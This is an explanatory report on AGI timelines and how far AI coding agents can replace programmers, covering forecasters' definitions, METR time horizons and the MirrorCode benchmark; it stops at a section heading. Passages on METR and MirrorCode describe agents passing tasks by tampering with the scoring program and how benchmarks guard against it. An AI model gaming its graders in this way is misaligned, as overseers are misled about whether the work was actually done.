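# AGI timelines and how far AI tools can replace human programmers on complex work

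## What the dispute is about and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most or all cognitive work. Forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive, and a few prominent people in the industry say that it already has. Much of the disagreement turns on programming, because AI has advanced furthest there: some systems now write, run and correct code for hours with little human input. Whether such systems can take over the whole of a programmer's job is a separate question from whether AGI is close, though people often argue about the two together. The sceptical position usually combines three claims:

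1. AGI is distant.
2. AI short of AGI cannot match human programmers on long and complex projects.
3. Programmers who use AI tools will therefore stay ahead of AI working alone for a long time.

Long AGI timelines imply that programmers will stay ahead of AI only if programming requires AGI. If a system can build and maintain software while being poor at law and management, AI could overtake programmers in five years even if AGI is thirty years away.

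In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research works backwards from a prediction by the AI company Anthropic to sketch how AGI might arrive by then. In the sketch, AI automates research engineering (the programming side of AI development) in December 2026, then AI research as a whole in February 2027, and reaches a very high level in most other fields in March. Redwood put the chance of AI reaching that level by early 2027 at about 6%, so the sketch is not a forecast. Programming is automated first, and the other steps follow within months only because automated engineers speed up AI research so much. Someone who doubts that speed-up could accept the same order but expect the later steps to take decades.

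The opposite combination is possible too. On a loose enough definition AGI could be near, or here, while large software projects still need people.

Augmentation means that humans do the work with AI help, while automation means that AI does the work without them. The claim that programmers will stay ahead means that a programmer using AI will outperform the same AI working alone. An agent that beats an unaided programmer doesn't refute this claim, because the programmer might outperform the agent when using it. A tool that makes programmers faster doesn't confirm the claim either, because the tool might do just as well alone.

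### What programmers do besides writing code

Before anyone writes code, somebody has to decide what to build. Customers and managers often ask for something other than what they need, and finding this out takes conversation and some knowledge of their business. The next step is design, which means dividing the system into parts, choosing how to store the data, and guessing which requirements will change. Bad design choices may not cause serious problems until a year or more later. Debugging means reproducing a fault and tracing it to its cause, which may be far from the symptom. In code review, a programmer checks a colleague's change for errors that the tests miss, and sometimes questions whether the change is needed. Maintenance continues for as long as anyone uses the software, because laws, security threats and the other programs it depends on keep changing.

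The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much of a programmer's job it does. Redwood Research noted that in autumn 2025, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude, the company's model, sped them up by only 20 to 40%. Yet Redwood estimated that AI was probably already writing most of the code they added to the company's software.

Long tasks are hard partly because small chances of error compound. If a project takes 100 steps, each step goes right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the project, the chance of finishing is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. With 500 steps, it is under 1%. The odds are better in real projects because a programmer or an AI system can notice a mistake and go back, so noticing mistakes matters as much as avoiding them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled human needs to complete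 it.

A task's difficulty for AI depends on how easily the result can be checked, as well as on the task's length. A computer can test the result of an easily checked task automatically, quickly and cheaply. For example, rewriting an existing compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) in another language is an enormous job, but anyone can check the result by running the old and new versions side by side. In Redwood Research's sketch, AI manages a project of this sort a month or two before it can do all the ordinary engineering inside an AI company. A judgment task, such as choosing what to build or which research idea to pursue, has no quick, clear test. Complex programming work mixes the two kinds of task. It also depends on context that nobody wrote down, such as why an odd-looking line is there, which customer relies on it, and what the team tried two years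 ago.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, writes and runs code, and corrects itself over many steps with little or no human input. The model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called a scaffold or harness, provides everything else, including tools, memory and instructions, and may coordinate several agents.

To fix a web shop that charges the wrong sales tax, for example, the scaffold sends the model a description of the fault, general instructions and a list of tools for searching, opening and editing files and running commands. The model outputs a request, such as a search for the word "tax", and the scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then requests one of the files and, after receiving its contents, proposes an edit. The scaffold makes the edit and runs the tests, which are small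 programs that check whether the software gives the right answer in known cases. If any tests fail, the scaffold sends the error messages to the model, which tries again. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the time or money runs out.

The agent relies heavily on the tests, which let it check its work in seconds, hundreds of times a day, without a person. But a test catches only the mistakes that its author thought of, so an agent can pass every test and still leave the shop charging the wrong tax in a country that nobody tested.

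Memory is the other weak point. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and long jobs exceed that limit. Scaffolds deal with this by having the model keep notes, or by compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games when the scaffold retained the model's earlier reasoning and used compaction. Any test result for an AI system therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

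With a better-equipped scaffold, an agent can also build its own tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a newer OpenAI model playing one of the same games, a maze with guards and patrols. The model first wrote a program to navigate the maze, then added one for combat, another to predict the patrols, and finally one to compare its predictions with what happened on the board. Human programmers build software in much the same way, but on a larger scale.

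### What forecasters mean by AGI

Published dates for AGI rest on definitions that differ a good deal, and the differences matter more for programming than one might expect.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses one of the most demanding definitions of AGI. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute asks its panel of experts when most of them will agree that such a system exists. Software development is one of the occupations covered, so AGI in this sense would outdo nearly all programmers at nearly all of their tasks, though the remaining tenth could include the decisions that matter most. But a system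 that did everything a programmer does would still fail the definition if it fell short in one other profession, so a late date for AGI in this sense is compatible with almost any date for automated programming.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs two questions about AGI timelines. The easier one, on "weakly general AI", requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human; work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to; do well on the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam; and learn an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. None of these involves programming, so a system could meet them all and be useless on a large software project. The harder question includes job-interview programming problems, a longer and tougher Turing test, and a wide range of exam questions. It also requires the system to direct a robot that assembles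 a model car, so a system that could replace every human programmer would still not qualify if it couldn't do this.

Anthropic avoids the term AGI and predicts "powerful AI". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a description quoted by Redwood Research, defines this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able, for example, to write difficult codebases from scratch. It can use a computer in every way that a remote worker can and work alone on a task for weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Redwood translated this description into three observable outcomes: AI automates AI research, the remote part of scientific research in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

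These definitions can't be ranked from easy to hard. Anthropic's requires genius in *most* fields, while the Forecasting Research Institute's requires very good professional work in *every* field, so which one AI meets first depends on how uneven its abilities turn out to be. Other definitions require only "most" and don't require genius. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, refers to highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. FutureSearch, which tracked how well-known forecasters changed their dates, used a similar standard (AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than humans) and admitted that it was a loose fit for some of the forecasters. Because definitions differ, two people who expect the same technology in the same years could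 give AGI dates that are far apart.

### Why "narrow" is the wrong word for today's agents

Sceptics often describe coding agents as narrow AI, a category that used to mean systems like chess engines, which play better than any human but can do nothing else. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates two properties that people tend to conflate when they talk about AGI: how many kinds of task a system can attempt, and how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow range of tasks, while the first large language models could attempt many kinds of task but did them badly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, dates AGI to those early models, arguing that predicting the next word in any text requires knowledge of nearly everything. Not all of the field's pioneers accept this. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't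 need to consume the entire internet to learn, and Ben Goertzel thinks a creative spark is still missing.

Whoever is right about the label, the model inside a coding agent also drafts contracts, solves equations and answers medical questions. It does some of this much better than the rest. One can put rough numbers on the unevenness. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model of capability C will score

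1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where α sets how steeply the score rises with capability. If C equals D, the predicted score is one half. Epoch then looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores it has collected. The scale is arbitrary; Epoch chose it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, stands at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. For a single field, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and estimates C again from that field's benchmarks alone.

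GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, scores 166 overall. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks this down into 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. Most generations of Claude models have also been stronger in software engineering than overall, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026).

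Astra's 170 means that it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with an overall index of 170 would be expected to. The score compares Astra with other language models, so it doesn't show that Astra is closer to human mathematicians than to human programmers. Epoch AI also warns against using the field scores to compare long-term progress in different fields, since the method makes them all rise at the same overall pace. Within those limits, the spread looks modest, as Astra's six-point gap between mathematics and software engineering is less than a third of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The model that leads in programming is a general model that is somewhat stronger in some fields than in others, not a programming specialist.

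Performance is more uneven across particular jobs. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, found Astra did worse than its predecessor on customer support for banks, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents. Applied to systems like this, "narrow tool" can only mean one that is useful for some kinds of work, such as programming, but does not match humans at every kind.

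### The claim that AGI has already arrived

*2026*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, declares that AGI is here and that coding agents are the first example. Sequoia defines AGI as the ability to figure things out, which it breaks into knowledge, reasoning and the capacity to keep trying until something works. It acknowledges that it is an investor and that this is a working definition, not a technical one. Its main illustration is an agent that looks for a job candidate. The agent starts with job titles, finds them uninformative, turns to conference talks and social media, and after 31 minutes has a shortlist of one. Sequoia concedes that agents still lose track and sometimes head confidently in the wrong direction, and it estimates that they work reliably for about half an hour. It expects their users to become managers of teams of agents. One can therefore accept that AGI has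 arrived in Sequoia's sense and still believe that programmers will be indispensable for years.

The dispute intensified when Astra was released. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying at the launch that people may look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and that "it might be about this model". Business Standard noted that OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, in a post that also mentioned that Astra was trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia units, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) pointed out that he did not define the term. Investors reacted little. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia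 CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported economists' view that an imminent explosion of growth ought to show up in real interest rates. Those rates, however, would reflect what markets expect from AI, and a system could be generally intelligent without causing such growth.

The best evidence for the claim comes from ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games mentioned above. Each game puts the player in an unfamiliar environment without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported two scores for Astra. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard set-up, which is the same for every company's model and preserves only the notes that the model writes down. It scored 99.9% with a second set-up, which uses OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning and compacting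 long conversations. With the second set-up, it also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 99.9%, and many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. As The Next Web explained, that comparison was unfair because Sol's score came from the Standard set-up and Astra's did not. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard set-up, which is still a huge jump from 7.8%.

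Astra's lower score may count against it, because ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, and Astra didn't. But human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so it is reasonable to let a model do the same. ARC Prize's more serious objection is that the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, unlike most work. The foundation said before it had any such result that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it stood by this while calling Astra a step change.

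Earlier in 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for language models, argued with Quattrociocchi and Capraro in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that those who announce its arrival have replaced this with high scores on fixed tests. ARC-AGI-3 complicates their argument because it is designed to put players in new situations. On the day of the launch, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he had urged on the field for years. He denied that this proved AGI and stressed that his verdict was tentative.

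He also measures AI progress against a list of ten tasks, on which he made a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. On 3 September he knew of no AI that had managed any of them; by 6 September, Diario TI reports, he conceded that Astra might manage one or two. His more useful prediction for the dispute about programmers is that Astra will do best where a machine can verify the answer and will struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world. A programmer's job includes both kinds of work, such as fixing a failing test and deciding what to build.

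## How long a programming task AI can finish: METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons measure the tasks AI can complete by how long they take people, so they bear directly on the claim that AI cannot manage long projects. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours, however quickly it finishes them. People often misread the horizon as how long an AI system can keep working.

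METR arrives at the figure in four steps:

1. People with relevant expertise attempt each task while METR times them. The task's length is the average time of the successful attempts, or an estimate if nobody succeeded.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

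The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. One contains very simple steps that take a person seconds. Another, HCAST, supplies most of the tasks that take a person between one minute and 16 hours. The third, RE-Bench, contains problems that an AI company might give to a contractor, such as finding images that fool a classifier.

The curve is a logistic, the same S-shaped kind that Epoch AI uses for its index:

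P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, P is one half. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × 4^(−1/β). A model with a large β succeeds at nearly all tasks shorter than its 50% horizon and fails at nearly all longer ones, so its 80% horizon is only a little shorter than its 50% horizon. The two horizons can be far apart when β is small, because success then falls gradually.

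### From half a minute to 16 hours

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), describes how quickly METR's time horizons have grown. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 raised this to 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 to 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 to three hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which had held the record for two months.

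In January 2026, between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, METR enlarged its task suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new suite, it estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a much slower long-run pace of a little less than two doublings a year from 2019 to 2025.

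Cotra, who now works at METR, had used the slower pace to make a forecast. In mid-January the leading model had a horizon of about five hours, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours in case the recent acceleration was real, and gave 15 hours as her 20th percentile. By early March, with Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, she thought the forecast was much too conservative. Claude Mythos Preview passed her 20th percentile in May. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists its horizon as "at least 16 hours".

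METR gave a lower bound because its suite no longer had enough hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest ones, so few remained to show where its abilities ended. The 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR told people to take the word "noisy" literally. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

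A rough calculation shows why the interval is so wide. If a model solves half of 31 long tasks, chance alone puts a margin of about 18 percentage points on either side of its success rate. If success falls gradually as tasks get longer (β of about 0.58, as Claude Opus 4.5's results imply), 18 points correspond to a factor of about 3.5 in task length, so an estimate of 12 hours could be anything from 3.4 to 42 hours. METR's actual interval extends further upwards because hardly any tasks in the suite are long enough to rule out the higher values. The many short tasks do little to narrow it, because the model solves nearly all of them and those results give almost no information about where it begins to fail.

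When data are sparse, the method of fitting the curve starts to matter. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. This change is small compared with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, but it came from a single technical choice.

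METR staff agree with critics that the suite has too few long tasks, but say that such tasks are hard to make however much is spent, and that the existing human timings alone took several researcher-years. One attempt, the MirrorCode suite that METR developed with Epoch AI, was less like the existing tasks than they had hoped. They also point out that much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same for every model. If the suite is too easy, all the horizons are too long, so a comparison between two models can be more reliable than either figure.

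### Why the 80% horizon is so short

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 50% horizon on METR's original suite as 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time. But its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models.

Suppose that failure were equally likely in every minute of a task, much as each step in a 100-step project might carry the same small risk. The chance of getting through a task of length t would then be

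P = 2^(−t/h)

The 80% horizon would be the t at which this equals 0.8, which is h × log₂(1.25), or 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that is 93 minutes, but METR's figure is less than a third of that.

The mismatch goes the other way for long tasks. With a constant failure rate, Opus 4.5 would succeed at one in five tasks that take a person about 11 hours. The logistic curve through METR's two points doesn't fall to one in five until about 52 hours, though that figure is an extrapolation because few of METR's tasks are anywhere near that long. Compared with an agent that fails at a constant rate, Opus 4.5 fails at more short tasks and, if the curve holds, would succeed at more long ones.

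Differences between tasks of the same length would produce this pattern. Suppose 16% of the tasks at every length are beyond the model, and on the rest it fails at a constant rate per minute of task length. If that rate is set to give a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the 80% horizon is 27 minutes, as METR found. The impossible tasks alone lower the model's success rate to 84%, so it can lose only four more percentage points before it drops below 80%. No one has shown that the true share is 16%, and a smoother mixture of easier and harder tasks could fit as well.

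Another possible explanation is that an agent's risk of failure is highest at the start, when it has to work out what the task requires, and falls once it is on the right track. Errors in the human times would also flatten the curve, because some tasks labelled as short would really be long and vice versa. We can't tell these causes apart from two numbers alone, but there is independent evidence that tasks differ a great deal. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar horizons in mathematics and horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, partly because the models interpret images poorly. Programming tasks surely vary less than that, though some of them also require things that a given model can't do.

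If tasks vary in this way, an 80% horizon could mean either the length at which the model has an 80% chance on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds at 80% of all tasks, including the unusually hard ones. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's data, argues that METR's figures correspond to the typical task, and that counting the hard ones would make current 80% horizons about ten times shorter. But the reanalysis treats the recorded human times as exact, and a task with a wrongly recorded time looks just like one that is unusually hard or easy. Some of the apparent variation in difficulty may therefore be timing error.

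Even if the measured time horizons were ten times too long, models would reach any given level only about 13 months later, assuming horizons keep doubling every four months, because a tenfold difference is a little over three doublings. The reanalysis likewise puts the effect on timelines at no more than about a year.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50% standard because employers want software that works, and a system that fails half the time isn't reliable. He adds that METR's suite looks exhausted only at the 50% level and would have plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. The figures partly support him. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's chart at about 4 hours, compared with at least 16 hours at 50%.

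How useful a 50% success rate is depends on how easily the user can check the work. If the user can detect a failure with a quick test, they can run the agent again. Two independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would give a 75% chance of at least one success, and four would give 94%. But the attempts are not independent if the failures are caused by the task itself. In the example above, repeated attempts could not raise the success rate above 84%, because the agent cannot do the remaining 16% of tasks.

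That gives a programmer who uses AI a possible advantage over AI working alone. If failures are predictable, the programmer can do the tasks the agent would fail and hand over the rest. METR's time horizons don't measure the size of this advantage, because METR tests agents and humans separately.

### Which tasks, which humans and what counts as cheating

There are so few long tasks that a handful can change a model's score. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded at none of the six tasks in the original suite that were between two and four hours long. Most of these were capture-the-flag contests, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The author suspects that the model did badly because AI companies were wary of teaching hacking skills in early 2025. A company that dropped this caution could lengthen its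 models' horizons by training them on such contests, using METR's published task descriptions to choose what to practise.

This is a good reason not to read much into a gap of a few months between two companies' models, but it is much less likely to explain the whole trend. Hacking contests might account for a doubling or two, whereas the horizon doubled more than ten times between GPT-3.5 and Opus 4.6, across models from two companies.

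The human times are less certain than the chart suggests. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to account for three things it ignored: failed human attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and tasks that nobody had completed. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. An increase makes sense because the people who finish a task tend to be the faster ones, so averaging only their times underestimates how long the task takes. Allowing for the uncertainty in the human times widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%.

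ErnestScribbler also tested the effect of all the timings being wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's. This moved the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. But multiplying every horizon by the same amount doesn't change their growth rate, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR may have timed stronger programmers on the harder tasks, which would distort its estimate of how fast horizons grow. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this. Stronger programmers finish sooner, so the harder tasks would appear shorter than if the people who did the easy ones had done them. The newest models' horizons would then be too low compared with those of the early models, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate.

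Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. An agent sometimes gets a passing score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. METR has counted such runs as failures, but the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes would reward the cheating, and leaving them out assumes that the agent cheats equally often on tasks it can and can't do.

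How cheating is counted can matter more than any of the statistical refinements. Suppose a model solves 50% of ten-hour tasks honestly, cheats on 20% and fails at 30%. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if the cheating runs are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If its success rate falls with task length as gradually as Opus 4.5's, and switching rules changes the odds of success by the same proportion at every length, its 50% horizon is 10, 24 or 43 hours, respectively. Counting cheating as failure seems right for judging whether AI can replace a programmer, because an employer who asked for working software didn't get it, but it underestimates what a model could do if it tried.

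Some critics suspected an error in the opposite direction because METR ran its tests with its own scaffold instead of the products that programmers use, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Many programmers felt that these products had improved as much as the models inside them. But METR had already tried both products and found no significant difference in the results. This is surprising because the scaffold affected the puzzle-game scores so much. Perhaps whatever makes the commercial products better doesn't help with METR's tasks because they are self-contained.

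### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's original paper lists several ways in which its tasks differ from real ones, and Witkin builds much of his case in *Against the METR graph* on that list. Every task must have a result that a program can score, which leaves less room for open-ended work and for judgment about what would be sensible. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. It rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. Witkin also thinks METR got its human completion times from a group that was too small and unrepresentative. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

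Lee makes a similar point about ordinary workplaces, where one task often depends on another, the goal can shift halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Marcus adds that a software engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years, so a suite of tasks that take at most a day or two leaves out much of the job.

METR's own list of limitations, which METR published in January 2026, is in some ways more damaging than its critics'. The organisation mostly builds tasks that current models can't do but might manage within a year or two. A collection chosen on that basis is likely to favour the kinds of work in which AI is about to improve. METR also mentions SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price ought to be a decent guide to the hours it takes, yet OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success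 rate. The METR researcher who reported this did not know why. If length doesn't predict failure on paid jobs, one can't expect a time horizon to predict which of them an agent will complete. (The same list gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.)

METR's task times come from generally skilled programmers. Naam notes that an expert in the particular area can often work much faster, up to ten times faster by some estimates. On a long project, an agent would have to replace the person who maintains the software, who at that speed might finish a 16-hour task in about an hour and a half.

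Witkin's conclusion goes too far, though. A suite of tidy tasks still measures progress on tidy tasks, which are part of every programmer's day, and a rise from 30 seconds to 12 hours or more is too large for flaws in the timings to explain. But the chart doesn't show how much of the rise carries over to untidy work. Evidence from inside the AI companies suggests that much of it doesn't. Naam puts the 80% horizon for real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, although OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that the success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October.

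### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published new results that address both the shortage of long tasks and the lack of untidy ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates publicly available models on skills that matter for AI research and development. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

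The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. With the longer tasks included, METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. So the trend continued beyond the range the old suite could measure, which had been uncertain while Mythos Preview's result was only a lower bound.

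METR can only estimate how long the new tasks take people. If it overestimates every task by the same factor, the horizons will be too long but the doubling time will be right. If it overestimates the longest tasks by more than the others, progress will look faster than it is, and if it underestimates them, progress will look slower. Programmers are notoriously bad at estimating how long a big job will take, and they usually guess too low.

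The open-ended tasks are more relevant to whether AI can take over a whole job. Much of AI companies' recent progress in programming and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt problems and strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for tasks that are easy to check but is harder to apply to tasks that require judgment. METR therefore included some tasks that require the kind of judgment automated AI research would need.

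In one of these tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers, who do this work professionally, scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, they found none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

The evaluation-design result is ambiguous. Newsroom America also reports that METR considers newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That rating is odd if none of the model's designs was useful. Perhaps the bar is competent work, and METR's staff would still not choose to build any of the evaluations. In that case, the models have improved a good deal within a year but have yet to produce anything that an expert wants. It would also help to know how often the same judges reject their colleagues' proposals,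 since a score of zero means less if they reject most of them.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised how people evaluate AI, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. He thought a fuller understanding would take much more work. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A time horizon needs a clear line between success and failure, and on a judgment task that line depends on who is judging. METR can say that a model has moved from below the line to slightly above it, but it can't yet turn this into a doubling time or estimate when a model will be as good as the people who did the scoring.

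## Rebuilding whole programs without the source code: MirrorCode

MirrorCode requires an agent to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. METR funded the benchmark and built it with Epoch AI as part of its search for longer tasks. In April, Rein (2026) presented preliminary results in *MirrorCode* as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take weeks. The full benchmark followed in June. It directly tests the claim that AI can't match programmers on long projects, but it uses the kind of long project that suits AI best.

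### What the agent gets and how its work is scored

All 25 programs run from a command line, where the user types a command and the program prints text. They include small Unix utilities, tools for compression, cryptography and bioinformatics, and interpreters, which run code written in a programming language. The agent gets a copy of each program that it can run but not read, the documentation, and some example tests. It has no internet access, so it can't look up the original code or download libraries that would do part of the work.

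An agent can use the runnable copy to answer questions that the documentation leaves open. If it were rebuilding a calendar utility, for example, it could check how the original prints September 1752, when Britain skipped 11 days. But running the copy doesn't show how the program works inside. Epoch AI points out that the agent therefore has to devise a structure for the whole program, whereas with the source code it could translate one piece at a time.

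Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, which come from the original's test suite, from real data and from cases that language models helped to write. The new program must print exactly what the original prints, including error messages, and Epoch AI counts it as solved only if it passes every test. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent, which could otherwise store the right answers in a table and look them up. The agent also can't pass by calling the original program, because Epoch AI runs the tests on a separate system that doesn't contain it. When Epoch AI explicitly told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

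The simple scaffold offers a command line, a text editor and a tool that runs the visible tests, and it uses compaction on long jobs. Many programming benchmarks cap spending at around $1 to $10 a task, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But in MirrorCode's main study, an agent could use a billion tokens (words or parts of words) on all but the largest programs, with no time limit. One attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

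### The results of June 2026

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI estimates that the best models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. All the models reliably rebuilt the smallest programs. When a model failed a task, it typically still passed at least 90% of the tests.

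Sources conflict on whether AI has rebuilt the largest programs. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of them. But Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the benchmark's developers as saying that AI rebuilt large programs, including pkl, Apple's configuration language with about 61,000 lines of code, which Opus 4.7 reimplemented. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Opus.) The most likely explanation is that the developers count near misses as "successfully reimplemented", since they use the same phrase for a program on which the best attempts failed one test. Alternatively, pkl may not be in the category that Epoch AI labels Large.

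On the strict standard, 17 of the 25 programs (68%) had at least one perfect run. This is higher than any single model's score because it counts a program as solved if any model succeeded once. Four more programs had a run that passed over 99% of the tests, and the other four had none. The agents did worst on ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also struggled with a mathematics package and a tool for authenticating email.

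Epoch AI has since kept a leaderboard with a different configuration, so its scores can't be compared with the June figures. It drops the small programs, which makes the average task harder, and keeps 15 medium and large ones, two of them private. Models attempt each program in two languages, usually Go, which is popular, and Ada, which has much less code to learn from, whereas the main study used six languages on the small and medium programs. Each attempt can use up to 10 billion tokens, which should raise scores, but is limited to seven days, which would have cut off the 19-day run.

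### How long gotree would take a person

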